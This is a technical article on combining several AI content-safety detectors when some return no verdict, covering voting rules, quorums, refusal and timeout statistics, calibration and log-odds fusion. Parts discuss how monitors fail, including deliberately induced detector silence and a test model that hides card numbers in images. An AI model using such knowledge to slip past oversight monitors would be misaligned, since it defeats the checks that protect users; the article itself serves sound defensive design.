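def decide(flags, passes, n, k):
    missing = n - flags - passes
    if flags >= k:
        return "block"
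    if flags + missing < k:
        return "release"
    return "undecided"
```

The second condition is met when more than n − k classifiers pass the item. Under 2-of-3, two flags block an item and two passes release it. Under 3-of-5, two flags, one pass and two missing votes leave the item undecided, because the final count could still be anywhere from two to four flags. Under any-of, one flag blocks an item at once, as in Traefik's gateway, but every classifier must pass the item to release it. The same test works with unequal weights if the gateway adds up weights instead of counting votes.

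In the running example, about 4,450 of every 100,000 requests lack at least one verdict. The early-decision rule settles all but about 240 of them, always with the same result the full 2-of-3 rule would have given. About 11 of the remaining 240 are harmful, more than four times the share in ordinary traffic. So the choice between pass, flag and hold affects few requests, but they deserve more care than average.

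The rule also saves time when nothing has failed. If A and B are fast and C is slow, the gateway can decide without C on about 97% of requests. But if it cancels C's call on those requests, the operator sees C's verdicts only where A and B disagreed, which is a poor basis for judging how good C is. To measure C fairly, the operator can let it finish on a random sample of requests. The log should mark cancelled calls as "not needed" so that they don't count as failures.

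The rule preserves the vote's result, but that result can still be wrong. If A and B both miss a harmful item, a 2-of-3 rule releases it whether or not C would have caught it. When the detectors are specialists, agreement between two of them may mean little. A filter for malicious links and a filter for hate speech will both pass a leaked password, and their agreement doesn't indicate whether the missing filter for sensitive data would have flagged it. Specialists need an any-of rule, under which an item can't pass until every filter has passed it.

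### How many verdicts should a quorum require?

Under the earlier assumption that detectors fail independently, the chance of reaching a quorum follows from their rates of silence. Let *sᵢ* be the probability that detector *i* is silent and *q* the quorum. For any group G of detectors, multiply the probabilities that its members answer by the probabilities that all the others are silent. Then add the results for every group with at least *q* members:

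P(quorum met) = Σ over groups G with |G| ≥ q of [ Π(1 − sᵢ) for i in G × Π sᵢ for i not in G ]

If every detector has the same rate of silence *s*, this simplifies to the binomial formula:

P(quorum met) = Σ from j = q to n of C(n, j) × (1 − s)ʲ × sⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j detectors from n. For the three example detectors, with silence rates of 0.5%, 1% and 3%, the first formula gives:

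| Quorum | Requests that fall short | Per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Three verdicts | 4.45% | 4,450 |
| Two verdicts | 0.05% | 50 |
| One verdict | 0.00015% | 0.15 |

Lowering the quorum from three to two removes almost 99% of the shortfalls. These figures are too optimistic if one event, such as an outage at a shared cloud provider, can stop several detectors from returning verdicts at once. If two detectors run on that provider, the shortfall rate for a quorum of two can't be lower than the provider's failure rate.

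Reaching a quorum doesn't guarantee a decision. With a 2-of-3 rule and a quorum of two, 50 requests in 100,000 fall short of the quorum, and about 190 more have exactly two verdicts, which disagree. These are the 240 requests that the early-decision rule leaves open. An operator who sets a quorum of two but no rule for ties has covered only the 50 that fall short of the quorum.

Under any-of, the quorum determines how much protection the operator gives up when verdicts are missing. A quorum of three releases an item only after all three detectors pass it, and misses 0.1% of harmful items. With a quorum of two, the gateway can release an item that A and B have passed even if C returns no verdict. On those requests it misses 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of harmful items, twenty times as many. If only A and C return verdicts, it misses 0.5%. A quorum that only counts verdicts accepts either pair, so an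 operator may want to specify which detectors it must include.

### Why fault counts from distributed computing don't carry over

The quorum rules used in databases, such as 2f + 1 and 3f + 1, keep copies of data consistent when up to f computers fail. They don't establish how many classifiers an ensemble needs, so the 3f + 1 rule is not a reason to require four detectors to tolerate a bad one.

*Weighted Voting for Replicated Data* (Gifford, 1979) introduced a scheme for files stored on several machines. Each copy has some number of votes. A program must collect r votes to read the file and w votes to write it, and r + w must exceed the total number of votes so that every read overlaps with the latest write. Suppose there are three copies with one vote each, and r and w are both 2. If a program writes a new version to copies 1 and 2, any later read must include at least one of them. A read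 of copies 2 and 3 finds two versions, and their version numbers show which is newer. One current copy is enough because the votes are used to guarantee the overlap, not to choose the most common content.

Gifford also calculated how often a quorum would be out of reach, using the same arithmetic as the formula above. If each of three copies is unavailable 1% of the time, a program that needs only one of them fails once in a million attempts, and a program that needs all three fails about 3% of the time. If the copies have 2, 1 and 1 votes and the read quorum is 2, reads fail about twice in 10,000 attempts. This calculation does carry over to classifiers, since it depends only on which members answer.

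The larger numbers deal with machines that may return false data, which computer scientists call Byzantine faults. Let f be the greatest number of faulty machines the system must tolerate. Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, worked out how much the groups must overlap in that case. The reasoning builds up in steps:

| Number | What it buys |
|---|---|
| f + 1 matching replies | At most f repliers are faulty, so at least one correct machine gave this reply |
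| 2f + 1 machines, if faults only cause silence | After f machines fail, f + 1 remain, which is still a majority, and any two majorities overlap |
| 3f + 1 machines, if faulty ones may lie but can't forge signed data | Two groups of n − f machines share at least f + 1, so at least one correct machine belongs to both |
| 4f + 1 machines, if the data is unsigned | The groups share at least 2f + 1; after removing f liars, f + 1 correct machines still give matching replies |

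On a network without a fixed time limit, a client can't tell a dead machine from a slow one, so it must be able to finish with f replies missing. The groups therefore have n − f members. For f = 1 and unsigned data, Malkhi and Reiter's rule needs five machines and groups of four, and any two such groups share at least three machines.

This all assumes that correct machines hold the same value. If one copy of a bank balance differs from the others, that copy is either out of date or faulty. But classifiers can disagree while working as their makers intended, as A and B do on 26% of harmful items. With f = 1, two matching flags prove that at least one sound detector flagged the item, but a sound detector also flags 1% to 5% of harmless items. Counting every wrong verdict as a fault doesn't solve this, because the rule would then have to assume that at most one of three detectors is wrong about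 any item. That holds for 96.7% of harmful items, which is by definition the catch rate of 2-of-3 voting.

The overlap is also unnecessary in a gateway. Replicated storage needs it so that a read can find what another program wrote earlier. A gateway sends one item to its detectors, collects their verdicts and decides, so it has no earlier write to find.

The bound of 3f + 1 also appears in the Byzantine generals problem, in which participants must reach the same decision by exchanging messages, and some of them may send conflicting messages to the others. A gateway avoids this difficulty because it collects every verdict and enforces the result itself. The operator has to trust the gateway, but the detectors never need to agree with one another. The 3f + 1 rule is therefore no reason to add a fourth detector to a 2-of-3 ensemble, though a fourth may still be worth having if it catches harmful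 items that the others miss. If an operator runs several gateways that share a stored list of blocked users, Gifford's rule does apply to that list.

Malkhi and Reiter's method lets a designer list which groups of machines might fail together, such as those with the same software or administrator, instead of setting a single limit f on how many can fail. This idea is more useful than their numbers, and an operator can make the same kind of list for detectors.

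### Antivirus voting shows how unstable a low threshold can be

VirusTotal, a scanning service owned by Google, has long run a much larger ensemble of the same kind. It sends a file to more than 70 antivirus engines, reports each result and lets the user decide how to combine them. It records missing verdicts separately from passes. Google Threat Intelligence's *File Analyses* lists distinct results for an engine that timed out, one that failed and one that doesn't support the file type. It also separates "harmless" from "undetected", which means the engine made no judgment either way. VirusTotal's *Alerts AnalysisStats* adds a count of engines that timed out consistently after several retries, and a count of all engines asked for a verdict.

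Most users discard this detail. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 93 research papers that described how they turned VirusTotal's reports into a single label. Of these, 82 set a threshold t and called a file malicious if at least t engines flagged it. Fifty of them used t = 1, the any-of rule. A fixed count of flags treats an engine that timed out the same as one that found nothing, so these researchers counted missing votes as passes, probably without thinking about it. Eight papers used a percentage of engines, which also required choosing whether to divide by the number of engines asked or the number that answered.

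Zhu and colleagues submitted 14,423 files to VirusTotal every day for over a year and recorded the verdicts of 65 engines. The engines changed their verdicts about 2.6 million times, and more than half of these changes were part of a flip that reversed the next day. Engine updates accounted for about two-thirds of all changes. Another 15% occurred between consecutive days with no change in the engine's version or update date.

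How much this mattered depended on the threshold:

| Flags required, out of 65 engines | Files whose combined label changed during the year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 41.6% |
| 2 | 3.1% |
| 40 | 30.2% |
| 50 | 45.0% |

Any threshold from 2 to 31 kept the share below 10%. The study tracked changed verdicts, not timeouts, but a flag that disappears lowers the count by one, just as a flagging engine's timeout does when the user counts it as a pass. The results therefore give a fair idea of how well a threshold withstands the loss of single votes. One unstable engine can decide the label alone at t = 1, while at t = 2 individual verdicts kept changing but the changes mostly cancelled out.

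A gateway with three detectors can't be expected to be as stable. When 65 engines scan a file, it can have 20 flags above the threshold, so losing one doesn't change the result. But if the gateway blocks items that at least two of its three detectors flag, a blocked item has at most one flag to spare.

A stable label can also be wrong. Zhu and colleagues tested the thresholds on 120 malicious files, made by disguising known ransomware, and on 236 harmless programs. Thresholds from 2 to 15 worked well when the harmless programs were not disguised. When they were disguised too, many engines flagged them for the disguise alone. Only thresholds between about 45 and 55 then kept false alarms low, but they missed about half of the malware. The engines' votes were also far from independent. Six engines gave nearly identical verdicts on 98% of the files, so two flags from that group are closer to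 one vote than to two.

VirusTotal's list of engines also changes, though more slowly, which again raises the question of whether to set a new threshold. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) found that VirusTotal regularly adds and removes engines in its reports on the same app, including engines that had labelled the app correctly. In *Maat* (2020), the accuracy of fixed thresholds on hand-labelled Android apps changed within four months. Both papers recommend that researchers rescan their apps and use the latest reports to find the best current threshold.

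That is slow for a large and changing ensemble. *Maat* points out that VirusTotal doesn't rescan files automatically and limits the number of requests a day. It is easier for a small gateway. With three detectors, there are only seven combinations in which at least one returns a verdict, so the operator can test each combination on labelled examples and store a threshold for it in advance. With ten detectors, there are 1,023 combinations, and the operator would need a formula to set the thresholds.

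### Abstaining when models agree too little

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) treats "no answer" as a normal outcome, unlike the voting rules described so far. Its method combines models that generate answers, and it targets harms that cannot be detected by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary picture. The method assumes that at least s of the models are safe, but does not require knowing which ones.

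The method runs for up to R rounds. In each round, it picks a model at random and draws one candidate answer from it. It then calculates how probable that answer is under every model, and accepts the answer with this probability:

(average of the s smallest probabilities) ÷ (average of all the probabilities)

Suppose there are three models, s is 2, and the models give a candidate probabilities of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.25. The two smallest average 0.025 and all three average 0.10, so the method accepts the candidate a quarter of the time. If only one model could produce the candidate, the two smallest probabilities are zero and the method always rejects it. The method abstains if it accepts nothing in R rounds.

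Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of a harmful answer is at most R, the number of rounds, times the average risk of the s safest models. If the two safest models each produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts, four rounds give a risk of at most four in a million, whatever the third model does. More rounds reduce abstentions but weaken the guarantee. The abstention rate also depends on the safe models' overlap, which is how much probability they place on the same answers. With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, the method abstains with probability at most 0.9 to the power R, which is 35% after ten rounds and 12% after twenty.

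In a small test, the team used an image model to set up two ordinary sources and one that hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 prompts. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. Thirty prompts are too few to show that the true rate of hidden numbers or of four-round abstentions is zero, since both 95% confidence intervals reach 12%. The test was also easy, because the source that hid card numbers put all its probability on its own pictures and so stood out clearly. Kalai and colleagues present it as a check that the mechanism works.

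The formula also applies to detectors that answer only flag or pass. Kalai and colleagues note that for such binary decisions, overlap is the same as agreement. Suppose an operator trusts at least two of three detectors, A, B and C, and C returns no verdict. At least one of A and B is then trustworthy, so s is 1, and the formula uses only the smaller of their two probabilities for each answer. If A and B both flag the item, the smaller probability for a flag is 1 and the method returns a flag. If they disagree, the smaller probability is 0 for either answer and the method abstains. This is the same as the early-decision rule for 2-of-3. A known weakness is that when s is 1, a single bad participant can force an abstention every time, here by contradicting the other detector.

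The main obstacle for long texts is too little overlap between models. Two safe language models may almost never give the same paragraph a similar probability, and the method would then nearly always abstain. Kalai and colleagues expect it to work better for short, tightly specified outputs. They also call their problem "more forgiving" than Byzantine agreement, which has a limit of one-third faulty participants, because the models don't have to agree on their probabilities and the method only has to draw an answer that is likely to be safe.

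A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), tries to reduce the abstentions. One version of its algorithm keeps every rejected candidate and, if no round succeeds, tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or answer. To answer, it shortlists the candidates that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the most support from the models that rated it highest. About half of the abstentions become answers, all of them candidates that the original method had rejected.

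## Does a detector's silence say anything about the content?

So far, we have assumed in the running example that missing verdicts are unrelated to content. Whether that is true depends on why the detector returned no verdict.

In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), the statistician Donald Rubin described values as missing at random if the chance of a gap depends only on what the researcher has observed and not on the missing value itself. Suppose older people skip the income question in a survey more often than younger people. If rich and poor people of the same age skip it equally often, incomes are missing at random, and a researcher who knows everyone's age can correct for the gaps. But if rich people skip it more often than poor people of the same age, the gaps are evidence about income, and a researcher who ignores them will get the average wrong.

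An operator can apply the same test to harm. The gateway has an item's length, its language and the verdicts that have arrived. Among items that match in these respects, C's silence is evidence of harm if C fails more often on the harmful ones, and evidence against harm if it fails more often on the harmless ones.

A regional outage affects items regardless of their content, so it is almost no evidence about any single item. A refusal can be strong evidence because the text itself provokes it. An unreadable reply may be weak or strong evidence, depending on whether the text caused it. When an input is too long for a detector, the gateway can measure the length directly. If harmful items tend to be longer, the length is evidence of harm, but the silence adds nothing to it, so raising the estimated risk for both would count the same fact twice.

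### How much a silence changes the odds

Suppose C is silent on 15% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, and one request in 100 is harmful. Among 100,000 requests, C is silent on 150 harmful and 2,970 harmless ones. When C is silent, the probability that a request is harmful is therefore 150 ÷ 3,120 = 4.8%, up from 1%. The odds of harm rise fivefold, from 1:99 to 5:99, because C is five times as likely to be silent on a harmful request as on a harmless one.

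If both rates were 3%, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 1%. If C were silent on 1% of harmful items and 3% of harmless ones, its silence would lower the probability to 0.34%.

C then has three possible outcomes instead of two. The table assumes that C still flags 95% of the harmful items and 5% of the harmless items that it answers:

| C's result | Share of harmful items | Share of harmless items | Probability that the item is harmful |
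|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 80.75% | 4.85% | 14.4% |
| Silence | 15% | 3% | 4.8% |
| Pass | 4.25% | 92.15% | 0.05% |

An item is about a hundred times as likely to be harmful when C returns no verdict as when C passes it. A gateway that records missing verdicts as passes loses this information.

The difference matters most when A and B disagree. With no information from C, about 8% of those items are harmful. If C is silent and the factor of 5 still applies, the figure rises to 31%, which could reasonably change how an operator settles the tie. But the factor may not apply in full if C mostly refuses blatant material that A would flag anyway, because A's flag then already provides much of the same evidence. A weighted rule that adds a term for silence needs to allow for this overlap.

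Whatever the ratio, at least two-thirds of C's silences must be on harmless requests, because C is silent on roughly 3,000 requests in every 100,000 and only 1,000 of those 100,000 are harmful.

### What studies have measured

Few studies report a detector's failure rates on harmful and harmless items separately. Most give a single total or test only one kind of item. Dahir's refusal rate of 4.25%, for example, comes entirely from responses to harmful prompts.

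The closest evidence comes from *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hateful posts that combine text and an image. GPT-5 refused to classify 261 posts, or 22% of the test set, while eight other models each refused fewer than 1%. Of the posts GPT-5 refused, 152 were hateful as a whole and one was harmless throughout. The other 108 contained hateful words or images but were not hateful overall, for example because the writer was condemning them.

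The strength of the evidence from these counts depends on the share of test posts that were hateful. If half of the roughly 1,180 posts were hateful, a refusal would multiply the odds that a post is hateful by about 1.4, but if 58% were, it would leave the odds unchanged. The researchers also deliberately included harmless posts with hateful elements, which are presumably much rarer in everyday traffic. If the harmless posts had been ordinary messages, a refusal from GPT-5 would probably be much stronger evidence of hate.

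Refusals can also vary by subject. Saffari and Pierri (2026), in *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify videos, and its safety layer blocked about 1.1% of them. The block rate was about 4.8% for videos found by searching for nudity and 2.6% for sexually suggestive searches, but zero or near zero for gambling, dangerous challenges and drugs. The audit therefore undercounts the most explicit material. However, the breakdown rests on only 23 blocked videos, and search terms only roughly indicate what a video contains. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar tendency in models asked to remove the toxicity from hate speech. The texts they refused were generally more toxic than average.

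Other studies found high refusal rates on harmless material. In *JudgeSense*, one judge declined 24.7% of a relevance test that used passages about COVID-19 research, and a second judge declined 5.1%. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a puzzle benchmark, a content filter blocked 585 of 600 attempts with Claude Fable 5.1 and none with GPT-6 Astra. Those models were solving puzzles, but the same filter would presumably block a judge on the same inputs.

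A silence multiplies the odds of harm by the detector's silence rate on harmful items divided by its rate on harmless ones. The rate on harmful items can't exceed 100%, so the harmless rate alone sets an upper limit on that ratio. For a judge that declines 24.7% of harmless passages, a refusal multiplies the odds of harm by at most about 4 on that kind of material. For a filter that blocks 97.5% of harmless puzzles, the limit is 1.03, so a block is practically no evidence of harm. A low harmless rate leaves a wide range of possible ratios. In *MultiQ&A* (2025), content filtering stopped GPT-3.5 on 2,293 of about 2.26 million answers to variations of quiz questions, or 0.1%, so the ratio could be anything up to about 1,000.

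A judge may also refuse because of a part of the item it wasn't asked to assess. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, the judge's refusals depended only on the question. If a detector like that is checking outputs, its silence is evidence about the user's request but not about the response. Refusals of Claude Code's classifier requests are ambiguous in the same way, since an earlier message can trigger them.

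#### Long inputs, slow verdicts and unreadable replies

Long inputs can fail a content filter even when they contain nothing harmful. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes sending encyclopedia text to six providers in batches of different sizes. Moonshot's filter rejected batches of 512 and 1,024 abstracts, and Z.ai's rejected every batch of 1,024, though both accepted smaller ones. One unacceptable passage is enough to get a whole batch rejected. If one abstract in 1,000 triggers a filter, a batch of 10 fails 1% of the time and a batch of 1,000 fails 63%.

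A timeout can also depend on content. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that checks an item against several policies and writes out its reasoning only for the policies it predicts will be difficult. It took 2.64 seconds on average with reasoning switched off, 11.55 seconds with reasoning on every policy, and 7.45 seconds when it reasoned selectively. With a five-second limit, its timeouts would fall mainly on items it treated as difficult. Difficult items are not necessarily harmful, since a blatant threat is easy to judge. The training data counted an item as difficult when sampled verdicts from three models tended to disagree, so a timeout would mostly suggest a borderline item. Na points out that a single-pass classifier such as LeanGuard returns its verdict in a fixed time, so if it times out, the cause is more likely to be the service than the content.

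There is even less evidence on unreadable replies. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that fewer than 3% of scores were unreadable for each of seven judges. Over half of the failures came from judges that gave the score in words or ran out of room before giving it. Each type of failure was about as common on altered texts as on the originals, within one percentage point, so the researchers excluded the failures as harmless. That may be reasonable for comparing average scores, but a difference of one percentage point can be large relative to rates this low. If a judge's replies were unreadable on 2% of harmful items and 1% of harmless ones, an unreadable reply would double the odds that the item was harmful.

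In *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (2021), the model answered neither "yes" nor "no" in 111 of 12,000 classifications. The published totals imply 78 such answers when the question was about sexism and 33 when it was about racism. The failure rate varied with the question, but the totals don't show whether it also varied with the correct answer.

The studies also differ in how they scored missing verdicts:

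| Study | Missing verdicts | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| *More Than Sum of Its Parts* | GPT-5 refused 22% | Excluded refusals; re-ran malformed replies |
| Saffari and Pierri | Gemini blocked about 1.1% | Excluded them, then recalculated with all as harmful and all as harmless |
| *JudgeSense*, relevance test | One judge refused 24.7% and gave malformed output on 22.4% | Excluded refusals; counted malformed output as disagreement; added worst-case bounds |
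| *EnigmaForge* | Filter blocked up to 97.5% | Counted blocks, connection failures and invalid answers separately |
| *Inside the Unfair Judge* | Under 3% unreadable | Excluded them |
| *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* | 0.9% neither "yes" nor "no" | Excluded them |

Excluding missing verdicts gives a fair average only if they are missing at random. Saffari and Pierri's recalculation is a useful check when nobody can label the missing items. In their audit, it changed the main harm rates by at most one to three percentage points. But missing verdicts that barely change an average can still matter to a gateway, which must decide on each item separately.

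### Sensors that stay silent by design

Engineers have built systems in which silence is meant to be evidence. *Censoring Sensors* (1996), by Rago, Willett and Bar-Shalom, studies networks of sensors that watch for something such as an aircraft and report to a central receiver. Each transmission uses power and bandwidth, so each sensor sends only informative readings.

Each sensor decides whether to transmit by calculating a likelihood ratio, which is how much likelier its reading would be with a target present than without one. Rago and colleagues proved that the best rule is to stay silent when the ratio falls inside one fixed interval and transmit otherwise, provided that the sensors' readings are independent given whether a target is there and the network limits how often they may transmit. When transmissions are very limited and the receiver needs strong evidence before it declares a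 target, the interval can start at zero, so that the sensor reports only strong signs of a target.

The receiver has the sensor's transmission rule, so it can treat silence as a reading inside the interval. Suppose a sensor transmits 60% of the time when a target is present and 2% of the time when there is none. It is then silent 40% of the time with a target and 98% of the time without one, a likelihood ratio of 0.41. If the chance of a target was 1%, one silent sensor lowers it to 0.41%, and three independent silent sensors lower it to 0.07%.

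Silence is reassuring in the sensor network, whereas a judge's refusal may be a warning. The network's designers also chose the two probabilities, while a gateway operator has to measure them. Even in the network, the calculation fails if a battery dies, because a dead sensor looks like one with nothing to report. Periodic "still working" messages solve that problem. An operator whose detector reports only flags needs the same kind of signal before treating silence as a pass.

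### How an operator can estimate the two rates

The estimate starts from the recorded cause of each missing verdict, but providers mark refusals differently. According to *JudgeSense*, Anthropic uses `refusal`, OpenAI-compatible services use `content_filter`, and Google uses `SAFETY` or `RECITATION`. A gateway that checks for only one of these will record a refusal rate of zero for the other providers. A gateway that checks only for error codes will also miss some refusals. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, the refusals arrived in ordinary responses with status 200. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) audits missing scores separately for each judge and measure, and an operator can do the same for each detector and cause.

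The next step is to replay the failed items later, without a deadline. This recovers many of the missing verdicts and shows which items fail again. It doesn't establish which items are harmful, so people still need to label random samples of the failures and of all traffic. If the same judge refuses an item again, the operator can use another judge or the human labels.

Two formulas turn the labels into rates:

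P(silent | harmful) = P(harmful | silent) × P(silent) ÷ P(harmful)

P(silent | harmless) = P(harmless | silent) × P(silent) ÷ P(harmless)

In the example, 3.12% of requests have no verdict from C, 4.8% of those are harmful, and 1% of all requests are harmful. The first formula gives 4.8% × 3.12% ÷ 1% = 15%, and the second gives 95.2% × 3.12% ÷ 99% = 3%.

If labels are expensive, the replayed verdicts can be used to roughly estimate the share of harmful items. Suppose C flags 9.3% of the replayed items. It flags 95% of harmful items and 5% of harmless ones, so the harmful share is about (9.3% − 5%) ÷ (95% − 5%) = 4.8%. This assumes that C is as accurate on items it once failed on as on others, which is doubtful when the item itself caused the failure.

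Each cause needs its own estimate because an average over all causes may describe none of them. Suppose C's 3,120 silences come from two causes:

| Cause | Harmful items | Harmless items | Share harmful | Effect on the odds of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 120 | 180 | 40% | Multiplied by 66 |
| Timeout | 30 | 2,790 | 1.1% | Almost none |
| Both together | 150 | 2,970 | 4.8% | Multiplied by 5 |

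An operator who applied the factor of 5 to every silence would be too suspicious of timeouts and far too relaxed about refusals.

#### What can go wrong

Harmful cases are few, so the estimates are imprecise. Suppose people label 500 of C's silences and find 24 harmful items, then label 2,000 ordinary requests and find 20. The estimated odds of harm are 5 times as high for the silences, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 2.7 to 9.1. Splitting the 500 silences by cause makes each interval wider. An operator can pool similar causes or label more of the rare ones, and should avoid basing a rule on a handful of cases.

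The rates also change during an outage. If an outage stops half of C's verdicts at random, C is silent on 57.5% of harmful items and 51.5% of harmless ones, so the ratio falls from 5 to 1.1. A gateway that kept using 5 would treat more than half of all traffic as suspicious because a server was down. Separating the causes of silence helps here too, if the gateway can recognise the outage. If it can't, a sudden rise in the overall silence rate is a good reason to stop treating silence as evidence. The estimates also describe accidental failures, and someone who makes a detector fail on purpose can change the rate on harmful items.

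A replay can succeed because conditions have changed. If an item timed out at a busy hour and gets a verdict when replayed at night, the operator can't tell from the success alone whether the item or the load caused the delay. Recording how long the replay takes helps, because an item that still needs nine seconds on an idle server is slow in itself. Replaying some items that C answered the first time gives a baseline.

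Filters can also give different results on identical requests. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Moonshot's filter let a prompt through twice, then blocked the same prompt ten times in a row. When the researchers searched for the passages that triggered it, they trusted a single block but accepted a pass only after three in a row. If an operator replays a refused item once and gets a verdict, the content may still have caused the refusal.

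Finally, an estimate applies only to the judge's current model and prompt. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* also tested GPT-5 in a mock courtroom, where one instance argued that a post was hateful, another defended it and a third decided. Refusals fell from 152 to 52 on hateful posts and from 109 to 25 on non-hateful posts. Total refusals fell by 70%, but the ratio of the refusal rate on hateful posts to the rate on non-hateful posts rose by about half.

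## How should detectors from different vendors be weighted when one is missing?

A measured ratio lets the gateway treat a missing verdict as evidence, but the gateway must still combine that evidence with the verdicts that arrived. A weighted average of the vendors' scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is hard to interpret even when every detector answers, because vendors define harm differently, use different cut-off points and attach different meanings to the same number.

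### Why vendors' scores can't be averaged as they come

The original Llama Guard sorts harm into six categories, NVIDIA's first Aegis models use 13, and *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) uses 996 labels under 16 headings. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used models from three vendors to assign each item to one of 13 harm categories or a harmless one. It kept an item only if at least two models chose the same category, which removed 4.8% of the items on finance, medicine and law. This rule drops an item that all three models label harmful if each chooses a different category. A gateway that counted votes by category could release such an item even though all three detectors flagged it.

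Detectors also differ in their cut-offs. *AEGIS* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of Llama Guard trained on the same data, one treating ambiguous items as unsafe and the other treating them as safe. On NVIDIA's test set, both scored 0.941 on AUPRC, which measures how well a detector ranks harmful items above harmless ones, whatever the cut-off. On F1, which depends on the cut-off, the stricter version scored 0.85 and the more permissive one 0.76. On a test set from OpenAI, their F1 scores were 0.68 and 0.77. On NVIDIA's test set, OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.895 on AUPRC but only 0.34 on F1, and Google's Perspective API scored 0.860 and 0.24. Both services ranked the items fairly well, but their cut-offs didn't suit NVIDIA's definition of harm.

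Calibration is a separate problem. A detector is well calibrated if 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 are harmful. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group a detector's verdicts by confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps. A group with an average confidence of 95% but only 80% correct verdicts has a gap of 15 percentage points.

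In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to classify safety. The lowest average calibration error was 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on responses, and the researchers consider anything above 10% poor. Several models gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. On prompts written to defeat safety training, one model had an F1 of 0.928 but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a model can classify accurately and still give misleading confidence scores. The researchers left out commercial services because their scores can't simply be read as probabilities.

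Liu and colleagues also gave the models a single space as a prompt. WildGuard gave it a 99.5% probability of being safe, and one Aegis model gave it 29.4%. If a gateway sent blank text by mistake, WildGuard would therefore pass it and the Aegis model would flag it.

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent comparison of 13 guard models, found average errors between 8.75% and 25.77%. The same model's error could also vary widely between test sets. The smaller Granite Guardian model had an error of 3.3% on one set of responses and 65.4% on harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

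Temperature scaling is a common correction that divides a model's raw log-odds by a constant, usually to make its confidence less extreme. *From Detection to Decision* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a detector for prompt injection (text that tries to redirect an AI system). The larger version's calibration error fell from 82% to 57%, but it still missed 39,119 of 41,981 attacks, the same number as before, because scaling changes how confident a verdict is without moving it across 0.5.

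Even a perfectly calibrated score depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. Lek and colleagues' own model, LLaDA-Guard, converts its evidence into a probability by assuming that half of all items are harmful, so a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If only one request in 100 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of 8.3%. To combine detectors, the gateway therefore needs the strength of each one's evidence, separate from any assumed rate of harm.

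### Adding evidence instead of averaging scores

Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for combining yes-or-no decisions from several sensors. The rule starts with the odds of harm before any verdict arrives, which are 1 to 99 in the running example, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each verdict. A flags 90% of harmful items and 2% of harmless ones, so its flag multiplies the odds by 45. It passes 10% of harmful items and 98% of harmless ones, so its pass multiplies them by 0.102.

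Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of harm = ln(P(harmful) ÷ P(harmless))
  + Σ ln(catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate), over the detectors that flag
  + Σ ln((1 − catch rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)), over the detectors that pass

The starting value is ln(1 ÷ 99) = −4.60. Each verdict adds the following amount:

| Detector | A flag adds | A pass adds |
|---|---|---|
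| A | ln(0.90 ÷ 0.02) = 3.81 | ln(0.10 ÷ 0.98) = −2.28 |
| B | ln(0.80 ÷ 0.01) = 4.38 | ln(0.20 ÷ 0.99) = −1.60 |
| C | ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94 | ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95) = −2.94 |

B rarely flags harmless items but misses a fifth of harmful ones, so its flag is the strongest evidence of harm and its pass is the weakest evidence of safety.

If a missing verdict multiplies the odds by some factor, it adds the natural logarithm of that factor to the log-odds. If it doesn't change the odds, the factor is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the gateway can leave the term out. The factor of 5 from the earlier example adds 1.61.

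Suppose A flags an item, B passes it and C's silence means nothing. The total is −4.60 + 3.81 − 1.60 = −2.39. The odds are then e^−2.39 = 0.092, and the probability of harm is 0.092 ÷ 1.092 = 8.4%. The next table gives the probability for every combination:

| A and B | C flags | C silent, no information | C silent, odds × 5 | C passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 99.9% | 97% | 99.5% | 66% |
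| A flags, B passes | 64% | 8.4% | 31% | 0.5% |
| A passes, B flags | 61% | 7.6% | 29% | 0.4% |
| Both pass | 0.4% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

When a detector's silence is informative, the fact that it returned a verdict is informative too. With the silence rates behind the factor of 5, C returns a verdict on 85% of harmful items and 97% of harmless ones. Any verdict from C therefore adds ln(0.85 ÷ 0.97) = −0.13 to the log-odds that the item is harmful, on top of the weight of the verdict itself. If A and C flag an item and B passes it, this lowers the probability that the item is harmful from 64% to 60%.

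#### From a probability to a decision

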